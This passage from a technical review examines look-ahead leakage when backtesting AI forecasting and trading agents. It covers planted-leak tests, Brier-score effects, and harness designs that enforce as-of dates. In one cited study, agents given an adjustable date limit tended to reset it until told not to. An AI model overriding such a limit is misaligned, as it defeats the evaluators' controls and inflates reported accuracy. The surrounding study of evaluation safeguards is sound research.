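Finding zero leaks means little until someone has shown that the detector works, because a detector that catches nothing will find zero leaks in a log of any size.

### Planting leaks to test the detector

One way to test a leak detector is to put known leaks into a log and see whether it finds them. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, a trading benchmark from November 2026, tested its own look-ahead check this way, the one compared earlier to Fonseca's two-run detector. The benchmark's harness gives an agent prices and news headlines after every fifth trading day, and the agent decides what to buy and sell. The check replaces everything after a chosen cut day with random data, and a run fails if this changes anything the agent saw up to that day.

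The test planted four kinds of leak in four recorded runs from each of three years, for a total of 48 leaks. It first used the benchmark's standard cut days, at 30%, 55% and 80% of each period, and then moved each cut to the nearest day when the agent made a decision.

| Planted leak | Standard cut days, 2026 | Standard cut days, 2020 and 2022 | Decision days, all years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evening headlines shown at that day's close | 0 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |
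| The next day's return shown | 0 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |
| Headline times read four hours early | 0 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |
| One headline in twenty dated three days early | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |

The standard check missed 12 leaks, all in 2026, because the agent made no decisions on that year's cut days. Suppose an agent decides at Monday's close and a fault shows it Monday evening's headlines. If the cut falls on Monday, the check replaces those headlines with random ones, which changes the agent's input and reveals the leak. If the cut falls on Wednesday, the check leaves the Monday headlines unchanged and misses the leak. The headlines dated three days early were easier to catch because they could appear in the agent's input for a decision made up to three days before the cut.

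Without the planted leaks, a pass in 2026 would have looked as reassuring as a pass in 2022. The corrected check raised no false alarms on the 12 runs without planted leaks, and another 109 recorded runs all passed. It caught all 48 planted leaks, but these were only four faults repeated twelve times each, so the result provides little evidence that it would catch other kinds of fault.

This check works because the harness controls all the data the agent sees. Nobody can randomise the later web, so for a search agent the evaluator has to plant leaks in saved search results. For example, the evaluator could take 200 results that people have confirmed as clean, add later information to 100 of them, and mix all 200 into the log without marking them. If the judge flags 80 of the altered results and 2 of the unaltered ones, its sensitivity is about 80% and its specificity about 98%. A later audit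 that found no leaks in 1,000 results would have an upper bound on the leak rate of 3 / (1,000 × 0.8), or about 0.4%, instead of 0.3%.

The planted leaks should be as varied and as hard to find as real ones. A sentence with a full date is easy to find, so the set should also include undated remarks, boxes of related articles, and lists that lack an expected event. It is best to use leaks that people have found in other logs, because an evaluator who invents leaks may write only the kinds that the judge's instructions already describe.

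## How much leaked information changes the answers

A leakage rate measures how often later information reached an agent, but not how much it changed the agent's answers. Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls and 30 of the replies contain a copyright line dated after the as-of date. Its leakage rate is 30%, but the leaks don't change its forecast. If another agent makes 100 calls and one reply reveals the outcome, its rate is only 1%, but its forecast may be almost perfect.

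### Forecasts from leaking and clean pages

El Lahib and colleagues had a model, gpt-oss-120b, forecast the same 93 yes-or-no questions with and without later information, using different selections of pages from their audit of Google's date filter. The questions opened in 2025, after the model's training cutoff, so its training data could not include the outcomes. For each question, Google had returned at least one page that revealed the answer.

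| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Weak hint or stronger | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Major signal or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| The answer only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

About five strongly leaking pages cut the mean score by more than half, while 73 clean pages made almost no difference. With the leaking pages, half of the forecasts were within 12 percentage points of the outcome, but the mean score was still 0.108 because some forecasts remained badly wrong. Ten completely wrong answers out of 93 would be enough to produce that mean.

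The model therefore sometimes had strong evidence of the outcome and didn't use it. Its instructions may have contributed, because they told it that the conditions for a "yes" had not yet been met and that it should give extra weight to the status quo. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that the model did slightly worse with only the answer pages because it lacked supporting evidence. But the difference of 0.021 equals about two completely wrong answers, so it could easily be chance.

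The drop from 0.242 to 0.108 probably overstates how much leaks help in an ordinary search. The two conditions differ in length as well as leakage, and a model may do better with five relevant pages than with 73 mixed ones, even if all are clean. Five clean pages chosen for relevance would have been a fairer comparison. An agent would also normally receive clean and leaking pages together, which the experiment didn't test. Every question in the experiment had a page that revealed the answer, compared with 41% of questions in the full Google audit.

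One model also served as both judge and forecaster. El Lahib and colleagues warn that it may have misread a page the same way in both roles. If the judge mistook an accurate old prediction for a leak, the experiment counted the forecaster's legitimate improvement from that page as an effect of leakage.

Tao and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the forecaster search results without sorting them by leakage. They had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast the 60 questions from their filter test using either of two sets of results. One set was saved while the questions were open. The other came from repeating the same searches with a date filter after the outcomes were known.

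| Search results | Results with later information | Questions with the outcome all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tavily, saved before the outcome | 3% | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, filtered afterwards | 17% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, filtered afterwards | 18% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered afterwards | 27% | 92% | 0.080 |

The improvements with Tavily and Exa were too large to be chance, but the one with Serper could have been. For comparison, four models that used live Tavily results on all 144 questions scored between 0.217 and 0.244, and the prediction markets' prices scored 0.176. Leaks therefore made a model that forecasts worse than the market look much better than the market. The 0.087 gain with Tavily was more than three times the gap between the best and worst of the four models.

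Serper and Tavily returned nearly the same share of leaking results, but the gain with Tavily was almost three times as large. The share of questions with a revealed outcome matches the gains better than the share of leaking results does. Serper's results may also have been less useful to begin with. On the full set, Gemini scored 0.255 with live Serper results and 0.218 with live Tavily results, so comparing Serper's filtered results with Tavily's live ones may understate the effect of Serper's leaks.

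An evaluator can't measure leakage just by comparing against a forecast made without tools, because legitimate evidence can help too. In the same study, Gemini scored 0.300 without any evidence and 0.218 with live results. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replayed past prediction markets with a frozen archive of Reddit posts. Searching the archive helped most models, but only when people had discussed the event beforehand. When the archive contained only speculation, searching it made forecasts worse.

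### Five agents with and without a filter

Chai and colleagues used 61 past questions from FutureX, a forecasting benchmark, to test agents that chose their own searches and pages. They ran each agent three times with ordinary web tools and three times with a filter called Time Machine, which removes later information and pages that reveal the answer. Scores range from 0 to 100.

| Model | No tools | Filtered tools | Unfiltered tools | Drop with the filter |
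|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.4 | 35.0 | 69.1 | 34.1 |
| GLM-5 | 11.8 | 30.9 | 67.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 33.1 | 64.4 | 31.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 12.1 | 27.1 | 60.6 | 33.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.8 | 22.8 | 47.8 | 25.0 |

Even with unfiltered tools, no agent came close to 100. Some pages had disappeared or moved behind paywalls, some searches missed the relevant page, and agents sometimes misread or distrusted what they found.

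The drop was 10 to 28 points on questions with few possible answers, where guessing works fairly well, and 30 to 50 points on quantitative or open-ended ones. One quantitative question asked for Apple's highest share price on 23 January 2026. Without the filter, GPT-5.4 gave the exact figure, $249.41, in all three runs. With the filter, it answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40.

The hardest category has 40% of the total weight but only 18 of the 61 questions, which makes the overall drop larger. If every question counted equally, GPT-5.4's drop would be about 26 points instead of 31.

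The drop may also overstate leakage because the filter removes some legitimate evidence. In a check of 150 page visits, 14 of the 55 pages the filter blocked were safe. On the question of whether the film *Bugonia* would receive an Oscar nomination for Best Picture, the filter blocked predictions that the magazine *Variety* had published before the announcement, because they listed the film.

This kind of mistake can bias the evidence as well as reduce it. The filter has access to the correct answer, so it is more likely to block accurate predictions than wrong ones. An article that left *Bugonia* off its list would not have looked like a leak. The remaining evidence may therefore point away from the outcome, and the agent may do worse than a forecaster could have done at the time. Chai and colleagues reply that agents can usually find similar evidence elsewhere, as this one did, so the main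 drawback is extra searching. The drop in scores doesn't show how often agents find such evidence.

The filter also missed two of 26 leaks in a check of 150 search calls, including a result that named the film at the top of the box office. Missed leaks raise the filtered score, so the measured drop is too small. Across both checks, though, the filter blocked 18 safe items and missed only two leaks.

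Despite the large drops, the ranking of the five models hardly changed, with only GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 swapping places. When all the agents have the same tools, leaks can inflate every score without changing the ranking much.

### How far a leak pulls a forecast

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* provides a formula for the gain from a leak. Let h be the honest forecast, meaning the one the model would have made with legitimate information only, and let y be the outcome, 0 or 1. The leak pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome:

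leaked forecast = (1 − w)h + wy

The honest Brier score is b₀ = (h − y)². The leak shrinks the distance to the outcome by a factor of 1 − w, so the new score is (1 − w)²b₀, and the improvement is

gain = b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ · w(2 − w)

Suppose an event happened, and a leak pulled two forecasts halfway towards 1:

| | Honest forecast of 0.30 | Honest forecast of 0.95 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forecast after the leak | 0.65 | 0.975 |
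| Honest Brier score | 0.49 | 0.0025 |
| Brier score after the leak | 0.1225 | 0.0006 |
| Gain | 0.3675 | 0.0019 |

The pull is the same for both forecasts, but the gain is almost 200 times larger for the first because the second was already nearly right. Partial leaks can also matter a lot. Under the formula, a pull of 0.5 yields 75% of the greatest possible gain, and a pull of 0.3 yields 51%.

The paper developed this model for memory leakage, so applying it to tool leakage is an extension. The arithmetic is the same, and the honest forecast is easier to estimate, because an evaluator can delete the late items from a saved tool reply and let the agent continue from there. The average forecast from several such reruns estimates h, and then

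w = (leaked forecast − h) / (y − h)

In the Northport example, the page with the opening date moved the forecast from 40% to 1%, so w is 0.975. But if the forecast without the leaked information is already close to the outcome, the denominator is tiny and random variation between runs can make w meaningless.

The model also leaves out leaks that mislead the agent. Suppose the Northport agent reads a September article about trams running on the new line, and the article doesn't mention that these are test runs without passengers. The agent might raise its forecast from 40% to 70%. Since the line missed its deadline, w would be −0.75, and the Brier score would worsen from 0.16 to 0.49.

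### Is an average leakage rate the wrong thing to audit?

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* concludes that an average leakage rate is "the wrong audit object" because the gain depends so much on the honest forecast. The paper's experiment with planted leaks can test that claim.

The researchers trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens (word pieces) of text, including news-style documents about forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, while the other's were the same but with the outcomes removed. They chose 988 questions on which the original model was uncertain and randomly assigned each one 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. The difference between the two copies' Brier scores is the gain from the leaks.

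The average gain was practically zero without documents, about 0.01 with one document, 0.04 with 16, and 0.063 with 64. Harder questions gained much more. With 64 documents per question, the gain was 0.010 for the fifth of questions that were easiest for the clean copy and 0.128 for the hardest fifth.

The formula predicted these differences fairly well, but it overestimated the gain on the hardest questions. The fitted pull there was 0.16, compared with about 0.5 elsewhere. Sorting questions by the clean copy's errors can exaggerate this pattern, because some of those errors are due to chance. However, the paper reports similar results with difficulty measured beforehand.

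These results show what can go wrong when someone tries to work out the gain from a leakage rate. Suppose that 20% of questions leak as strongly as those with 64 documents:

| Which questions leak | Average gain over all questions |
|---|---:|
| The easiest fifth | 0.2 × 0.010 = 0.002 |
| A random fifth | 0.2 × 0.063 = 0.013 |
| The hardest fifth | 0.2 × 0.128 = 0.026 |

The leakage rate is 20% in every row, but the gain varies by a factor of 13. The paper is therefore right that an average rate can't show how much leaks inflated a score. The rate is still useful, though. When leaks affect questions at random, doubling the share of affected questions doubles the expected gain. The rate also measures how often a tool's date limit fails, whether or not the agent benefits.

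### Adjusting an inflated score

If the average gain from leakage is B, the correction for a Brier score is simple:

adjusted score = measured score + B

B is harder to find. The paper proves that the forecasts and outcomes from one past test can't determine it. If the measured Brier score is 0.14, the honest score could be anywhere from 0.14 to 1, so B could be anywhere from 0 to 0.86, however many questions the test includes.

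A clean model, one that could not have learned any of the outcomes, can help show how much of a change in score comes from the questions themselves. Suppose a model scores 0.14 on questions from before its training cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while a clean model scores 0.19 and 0.21. The first model's score worsens by 0.06, but the clean model's result suggests that the later questions account for 0.02 of this. B is then 0.04, and the first model's adjusted score on the older questions is 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18.

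This comparison works only if, without leakage, both models would respond to the change in questions in the same way. When the researchers audited a Qwen3.5 model using GPT-5 as the clean model, they found no significant leakage. Replacing GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo raised the leakage estimate to 0.055.

Another method is to check whether scores suddenly worsen at the training cutoff, but it can also give the wrong correction. In the experiment with planted leaks, scores worsened by 0.052 at the boundary, while the average gain was 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model also learned to favour "no", which hurt its forecasts on later questions.

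For tool leakage, an evaluator can measure B directly by running the same agent with leaking and clean results, as Tao and colleagues did. B was 0.087 for Tavily's filtered results. If clean results exist for every question, the evaluator can report the clean score without any adjustment. If they exist for only a sample, the evaluator can apply the sample's B to the other questions, provided they leak in a similar way. B shouldn't carry over from one model to another, though, since the drop in the FutureX comparison ranged from 25 to 37 points across five models with the same tools.

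### Weighting claims by their influence

The weighted rate from Zhang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, measures influence within a single answer. It weights each atomic claim, meaning a single checkable statement, by its Shapley value.

To see how the weights are calculated, suppose the Northport agent supports its forecast with two claims, one about the signalling delays (clean) and one about the opening on 14 November (leaked). Its forecast is 60% with neither claim, 40% with only the delays claim, 1% with only the opening claim, and 1% with both.

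| Order in which the model receives the claims | Change due to the delays | Change due to the opening date |
|---|---:|---:|
| Delays, then opening date | 20 points | 39 points |
| Opening date, then delays | 0 points | 59 points |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 10 points | 49 points |

If φᵢ is the Shapley value of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 for a leaked claim and 0 for a clean one, the decision-weighted leakage rate is

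(|φ₁|ℓ₁ + … + |φₙ|ℓₙ) / (|φ₁| + … + |φₙ|)

In the example it is 49/59, or 83%, although only half of the claims leaked. With 20 claims, there are more than a million combinations, so the method tests a sample of at most 1,200.

The weighted rate can also be lower than the plain one. One real question, set as of 1 September 2018, was whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla. Four of the model's seven claims (57%) contained information from after that date, including the $20 million fine, but they had only 46% of the total influence. The model had dated the settlement to late August, and a web search corrected this to 29 September.

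To test search separately from memory, Zhang and colleagues used 827 questions whose outcomes came after the training cutoffs of all three models. The weighted leakage rate was 0.2% to 0.6% with only an instruction to respect the date, and 16.7% to 18.5% with date-filtered search, so nearly all of this leakage came from the search results.

They also propose TimeSPEC, a method for reducing leakage. The model searches with a date limit and drafts a forecast, then a checker examines the date of each claim. If any claim leaked, the model searches again and writes a new draft. The final step receives only the task and the claims that passed. On the same 827 questions, TimeSPEC lowered the weighted rate to between 2.7% and 4.2%.

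Another test used Qwen3.5-35B on three tasks whose past outcomes the model might remember. Each cell shows the weighted leakage rate, then a task score from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Task | Date instruction only | Date-filtered search | TimeSPEC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| US Supreme Court rulings | 11.7%; 0.815 | 32.5%; 0.835 | 5.9%; 0.818 |
| Basketball players' salaries | 58.5%; 0.635 | 61.7%; 0.889 | 12.8%; 0.695 |
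| Ranking shares by return | 26.0%; 0.704 | 73.3%; 0.724 | 12.2%; 0.613 |

Zhang and colleagues treat the gap in scores between date-filtered search and TimeSPEC as a sign of how much apparent skill came from leaks. The gap was 0.017 for court rulings, where older legal material is often sufficient, but 0.194 for salaries and 0.111 for shares. Their interpretation is plausible, but TimeSPEC also runs new searches and may discard legitimate claims, so leakage may not account for the whole gap. The three scores also measure different things, so the gaps are hard to compare across tasks.

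The table also shows that the weighted rate doesn't predict the gain. When the model could search, the rate almost tripled for both court rulings and shares, but each score rose by only 0.02. For salaries, the rate rose by about three percentage points and the score by 0.254. One likely reason is that the weighted rate measures how much of the influence came from leaked claims, not whether that influence improved the answer. An approximate salary from the model's training data and the exact figure from a web page both count as leaks, but the exact figure helps much more.

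Removing some leaked claims may not help if others point to the same event. In one share-ranking task set on 1 December 2019, the model ranked five healthcare companies perfectly for the next six months, citing the COVID-19 pandemic and Moderna's vaccine. After a checker removed the most obvious leaks, the weighted leakage rate fell from 55.7% to 30.5%. The new ranking still put Moderna first and only swapped the last two companies, because vaguer claims about a vaccine remained.

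Memory can also distort the weights, because the method calculates each claim's influence by having the same model predict again with some claims missing. If the model remembers the outcome, it may give the right answer without any claims, so a leaked claim appears to have no influence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TimeSPEC blocks leaked claims but leaves the underlying knowledge in the model.

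## Enforcing the as-of date inside the tools

TimeSPEC checks an agent's claims after the agent has read the pages they are based on. A harness can act earlier, because every tool call and reply passes through it. The evaluator gives the harness the as-of date, and the harness applies it to each one. The agent's instructions still include the date, but the agent can't change the limit, and enforcement doesn't depend on the agent keeping track of it.

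Letting the agent control a tool's date limit is risky. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave agents a Google search with an adjustable end date and asked them to fill in missing words in scientific abstracts. The agents tended to reset the date, so the researchers added an instruction forbidding it. The agents ran on models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and newer models may behave better.

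In the harness that Ma and colleagues built, the search tool accepts only a query. With that design, the Northport agent's third call would look like this:

```
The agent writes:    search(query = "Northport tram signalling tests")

The harness sends:   search(query = "Northport tram signalling tests",
                            end_date = "2025-06-01")
```

The tool's definition allows no other field, so the agent can't enter its own date. The harness also rejects requests to turn on other tools or the model provider's web search, but it can't rule out undisclosed searches by the provider. Limits on tools also can't stop a model from recalling an outcome, so Ma and colleagues reduce memory leakage through their choice of questions.

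### A filter that doesn't know the question

A date limit alone lets edited pages through, so Ma and colleagues add a second model that reads the results. One run goes as follows:

1. The harness admits a question only if the model's recorded training cutoff is no later than the as-of date.
2. The agent writes a query. The harness adds the date and sends it to the search service Tavily, which returns up to five results.
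3. The filter model reads each result and decides whether to keep or drop it.
4. The harness adds the kept results to the agent's context.
5. The agent searches again or answers. After four searches, the harness removes the search tool and asks for an answer.

The filter model receives the as-of date and each result's title, address, date and text. It doesn't receive the question, the possible answers or the agent's reasoning, so it has no basis for favouring evidence that points to one outcome. Its instructions are to drop a result when the case is unclear. If it fails to give a valid verdict, the harness tries again, and drops the result if that also fails. Dropping a result removes its title and address as well as its text.

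When no results are left, the harness also deletes the search service's summary. An evaluator copying this design should always delete the summary, because it can repeat a fact from a dropped result even when other results remain.

Ma and colleagues tested the filter by having four models answer the same 300 questions under three conditions. Both search conditions used the same saved results, so changes in the web could not affect the comparison. Scores run from 0 to 100.

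| Model | No search | Date limit and filter | Date limit only | Results the filter kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 | 42.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 | 40.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 | 40.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 | 42.6% |

Adding the filter lowered every model's score by at least 12 points. In the main benchmark, only 11 points separated the best of 27 model configurations from the worst, so readers can't compare scores across papers unless they know which evaluators filtered the results.

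It is unclear how much of the drop comes from blocked leaks. The filter discarded nearly 60% of the results, including legitimate schedules and forecasts. In the test by Tao and colleagues, about 18% of Tavily's date-limited results contained later information. If the share was close to that here, most of the discarded results were clean. The share may have been higher, because these questions have as-of dates only one day before the outcome. The remaining results were fairly clean, with a leakage rate of 1.37%.

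The filter left GPT-OSS 120B with few search results for a question about the 2026 Hugo Award nominees for best book series. The agent ran four searches that returned five results each, and the filter kept one, two, zero and one of them. Most of the remaining pages explained the nomination rules. The agent named one of the four correct series.

The filter accounted for about two thirds of all requests in the project's records (333,009, compared with 84,188 for forecasting). It used a cheap model to read short texts, so it cost only $114 at list prices, compared with $775 for forecasting. Reproducibility is a bigger problem than cost, because the live search may return different results next month. An exact repeat therefore has to use the saved results.

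### A filter that knows the answer

Chai and colleagues give their filter, Time Machine, the question and the correct answer as well as the as-of date. It applies two rules:

- Drop anything that states or strongly implies the answer, whatever its date.
- Drop anything that carries a date after the as-of date, whatever its content.

Knowing the answer helps the page filter most with undated text. The headline "Coventry 2-1 Leicester" has no date, and a filter without the question would have to work out which match it describes. But the page filter keeps undated text that doesn't reveal the answer. If Coventry's goalkeeper was injured the day after the as-of date, an undated report of the injury could get through, even though it would help a forecaster.

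In the checks described earlier, the filter missed two of 26 leaks in searches and none of the 41 in page visits, though by the rule of three it could still miss up to about 7% of leaking pages. It also blocked 18 safe items. Chai and colleagues accept these false alarms because a missed leak can end the forecasting task at once, while after a wrongly blocked page the agent usually just has to search again.

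To test whether filtered scores predict live ones, they also compared 11 filtered runs of five methods with the same methods' live scores from one week of FutureX in May 2026. The Pearson correlation was 0.92, which means that a straight line fitted to the filtered scores accounts for about 85% of the variation in live scores.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than 11 data points suggest. All runs of a method share one live score, so the comparison contains only five live results, and four of the five methods use the same model, GPT-5.4. Correlation also ignores constant differences, so the coefficient would still be 0.92 if the filter lowered every score by ten points. The result therefore supports using filtered tests to choose between agent designs, but not treating a filtered score as an estimate of live accuracy.

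It also doesn't show that the filter makes the scores predictive. Removing the filter hardly changed the ranking of five models on past FutureX questions, so unfiltered scores might track live ones nearly as well.

### Pages saved in advance

An evaluator who saves pages early enough doesn't have to judge each page's content. According to Ma and colleagues, the tool in *Bench to the Future* (Wildman and colleagues, 2025) sends the agent's query to a live search engine but returns only pages that the developers have already saved.

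The date on which someone saved a copy is much better evidence than the publication date on the page. If a copy of page e was saved at time crawl(e), then all its text existed by then:

available(e) ≤ crawl(e)

Any copy saved by the as-of date is therefore admissible, even if the live page changes the next day. A copy saved between the as-of date and the outcome can't contain the outcome, but it may contain news from after the as-of date. Ranking bias remains because the live search engine still selects among the saved pages.

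The main drawback of a frozen collection is limited coverage, because the developers must guess what future agents will look for. Suppose they saved the newspaper articles about Northport's tram but not the signalling contractor's bulletin. An agent that thought to look for the bulletin would not find it, and would score no better than one that never looked. Chai and colleagues raise a similar objection, arguing that frozen collections differ from the live web both in coverage and in how agents interact with them.

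Ma and colleagues add that each new generation of models needs new questions and new saved pages. Their own questions also expire once a model's training data covers the outcomes, but the team can add new ones without collecting pages first.

### Databases that keep every version

A versioned database stores each revision as a separate record instead of overwriting the old one. The collection that Jiang and colleagues built for equity research held 3,430,336 document versions on 15 October 2026. Each version has an availability time, and an agent can use it only if that time is before the task's as-of date. If a company corrects its February revenue figure in November, an agent with a June as-of date still gets the original figure.

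The limit has to cover more than search. An agent that found an old report through a dated search could otherwise download the newest spreadsheet and calculate growth from later figures. Jiang and colleagues therefore apply the same check in every tool:

- Search finds only eligible versions, and the page reader opens only those.
- Downloads and cached results go through the same check.
- A query to a data table saves its result, so a later revision can't change it halfway through the analysis.
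- The agent can run calculations on its files, but the environment where it does so has no network access.

This keeps out edited pages and restated figures if the availability times are right. Jiang and colleagues say they establish these times when they collect a document. For records with unverified dates, however, the date limit depends on the judgment of language models, which estimate the publication date and look for later updates. The researchers exclude a record only if they can't establish a reliable time.

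The approach also needs years of systematic collection (the database takes up 1.52 terabytes), and nobody can add a version that disappeared before it was saved. It suits finance, where companies and regulators publish dated documents, better than questions whose evidence could be anywhere on the web.

If only the final version of a record exists, an evaluator can try to reconstruct the earlier one. *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (Sahu and Arora, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft that does this for simulated company records. In its example, a payment service fails at 18:42 and engineers fix it by 20:55. An agent tested as of 19:05 should find an open incident with three log entries, but the final record has ten entries, a cause and the status "resolved". Filtering out records created after 19:05 wouldn't remove the later details, because the incident record was created at 18:42.

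The system rebuilds the record in two steps. First, ordinary code deletes the later log entries and empties any field with a later time. A language model then works out what the code can't, such as the status at 19:05, and rewrites any description that mentions later events. The system does this before the test and stores the results, so every agent gets the same records.

Rewriting the record preserves more evidence than dropping it, but the rewritten text may differ from anything a person could have read at 19:05. Sahu and Arora describe how to check the reconstruction as an open problem. It would be harder for real web pages, whose edits often have no timestamps.

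### Checking each date again

Li and colleagues' biomedical agents need current literature databases, where the dates are sometimes wrong. The tools send the date limit with every query, then check the date of every record returned. They also remove links to citing papers and block the paper whose findings the agent must reproduce. General web search is disabled, and the agent's programs can reach only approved data and software sites. After each run, an audit looks up every paper the agent came across or cited from memory and flags any that first appeared after the limit.

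None of the 8,071 records that these tools returned had a date after the limit. This shows that the date check worked, but the count doesn't cover what the records contained, so an old record with a paragraph added after the limit would still count as clean. Li and colleagues warn that date filters and site restrictions don't guarantee that every source is free of answers.

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar harness for web search in *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning*, which turns past forecasting questions into training examples for smaller models. The harness adds a date limit to each search, then drops every result whose publication date is missing, unreadable or too late. They checked the dates of results from 200 runs with the harness and 200 without it, and had Claude Opus 4.8 read the results that passed the date check.

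| Out of 200 runs | With the harness | Without the harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| A result dated after the limit | 0 | 181 |
| Later information in a result with an earlier date | 23 | 101 |
| Neither | 177 | 14 |

The harness returned no records dated after the as-of date, but a check of their content still found leaks in 11.5% of its runs. That figure doesn't carry over to biomedical databases, whose records probably change less often than web pages, but it shows that checking record dates alone can miss a substantial number of leaks.

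Dropping undated results would also have removed nearly two thirds of the open-web documents that Tao and colleagues collected.

### Cutting off a program's history

Software projects are easier to rewind because Git stores every version. Each recorded change, called a commit, points to the one before it. An evaluator can pick a commit and keep only that commit and its ancestors, without relying on dates.

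*SWE-Time* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two such limits. In one task, an agent reads a report that a feature has stopped working and must find the commit that broke it. It receives the project's history only up to a point set by the report. In the other, the agent reads a request for a change and predicts which automated checks the change would trigger. It receives the files as they were before the change, without any history. In both tasks, network restrictions stop the agent from fetching the current project.

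The text of the report can still reveal the answer. Developers often investigate a fault and post the answer in the same discussion, so the researchers remove such passages and have people check every case for less obvious clues. They rejected one case about the Python language because the commit details gave away the answer, but the report had too little information without them. They also acknowledge that models may have learned the later history in training, since the projects are public.

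Removing the whole history would have been safer but made the first task much harder. On 300 of these cases, Claude Opus 4.8 found the right commit 62.0% of the time with the full permitted history, but only 28.0% of the time with just the list of commits and their descriptions, without the code.

### What blocking does to the remaining evidence

Filtering the web can remove better sources while leaving weak ones. In one question used by Chai and colleagues, the agent had to forecast the closing value of Japan's Nikkei 225 share index on 23 January 2026. Time Machine blocked the pages that gave the value, but let through an undated LinkedIn post with a figure of 54,110.5, which was from a different day. The agent searched for confirmation, found more copies of the same post, and forecast that value. The correct value was 53,846.87. A forecaster working on 22 January would have had ordinary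 market reports to put the post in context.

Filters can't repair ranking bias either, because they only remove results from a list that today's search engine has chosen.

The pattern of blocked pages can reveal the outcome, especially if the filter has access to the answer. Such a filter is more likely to block a correct prediction than a wrong one, as in the *Bugonia* case.

Suppose the Northport agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the tram will open on time. It tries to open an old article called "Why the tram will miss its deadline" and gets the notice "[ACCESS RESTRICTED]". If the filter blocks such an article half the time when the tram is late, but only a tenth of the time when it is punctual, the agent should lower its forecast to

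(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 12%

The agent has read nothing from after the as-of date, but the block reveals something about the outcome. This design fails Fonseca's test because it can block the same old article in one possible future and not in another. Chai and colleagues didn't test whether agents draw inferences from blocks, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A filter that isn't given the question avoids this bias, since its decision depends only on the result and the date. But the missing results can still reveal information. If a search for "Northport tram opening ceremony" normally returns five results and now returns none, the agent may guess that all five described a ceremony that took place.

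Some of these hints are easy to remove. The harness can return the same "page not found" message for blocked and missing pages, and request extra search results so that it always has five to show. To measure the effect of the remaining hints, an evaluator could give a model only the titles of old pages and whether the filter blocked each one, then see whether its forecasts improve.

### Live evaluation or replay

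Because of these flaws, some researchers prefer live tests to reconstructing the past. Ma and colleagues report that FutureX's developers reject backtesting because search results about past events reflect later knowledge. In a live test, the outcome doesn't exist yet, so neither the tools nor the model's memory can contain it. The agent also uses the same web that its users will, with no filter to remove good evidence or leave hints.

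Supporters of replay (retrospective evaluation with reconstructed information) object that a live question can be used only once. Ma and colleagues point out that writing and checking questions takes a lot of work, which is wasted if nobody can reuse them after the outcome. Live scores from different rounds are also hard to compare. For example, the system that Chai and colleagues entered in FutureX came fourth, second, first and sixth in four consecutive weeks. If a developer had changed the system after the third week, they might have blamed the change for the drop to sixth.

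Waiting for questions to resolve is an even bigger problem for training. Cai and colleagues note that a run on an open question can't serve as a labelled example until the outcome is known. Their harness let them use 12,378 questions that already had answers.

Live evaluation is better for estimating how accurate an agent will be in use, or for supporting a developer's public claim about its accuracy. Replay is better for comparing versions of an agent, finding faults and creating training data, because these need many repeated runs under the same conditions. An error in the filter matters less for these purposes, as long as it affects all versions equally. Replay is also the only practical option for questions that take years to resolve. In software, the evaluator can restore the files exactly, so the main added benefit of a live test is ruling out memory leakage.

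During a live test, the harness can save every tool reply, and later agents can use those replies once the outcome is known. However, a new agent will write different queries. In their comparison of search conditions, Ma and colleagues returned the saved results for a repeated query and, for a new one, the five saved results with the most similar wording. That is good enough to test a small change to an agent's instructions, but an agent that searches very differently would need a new live test.
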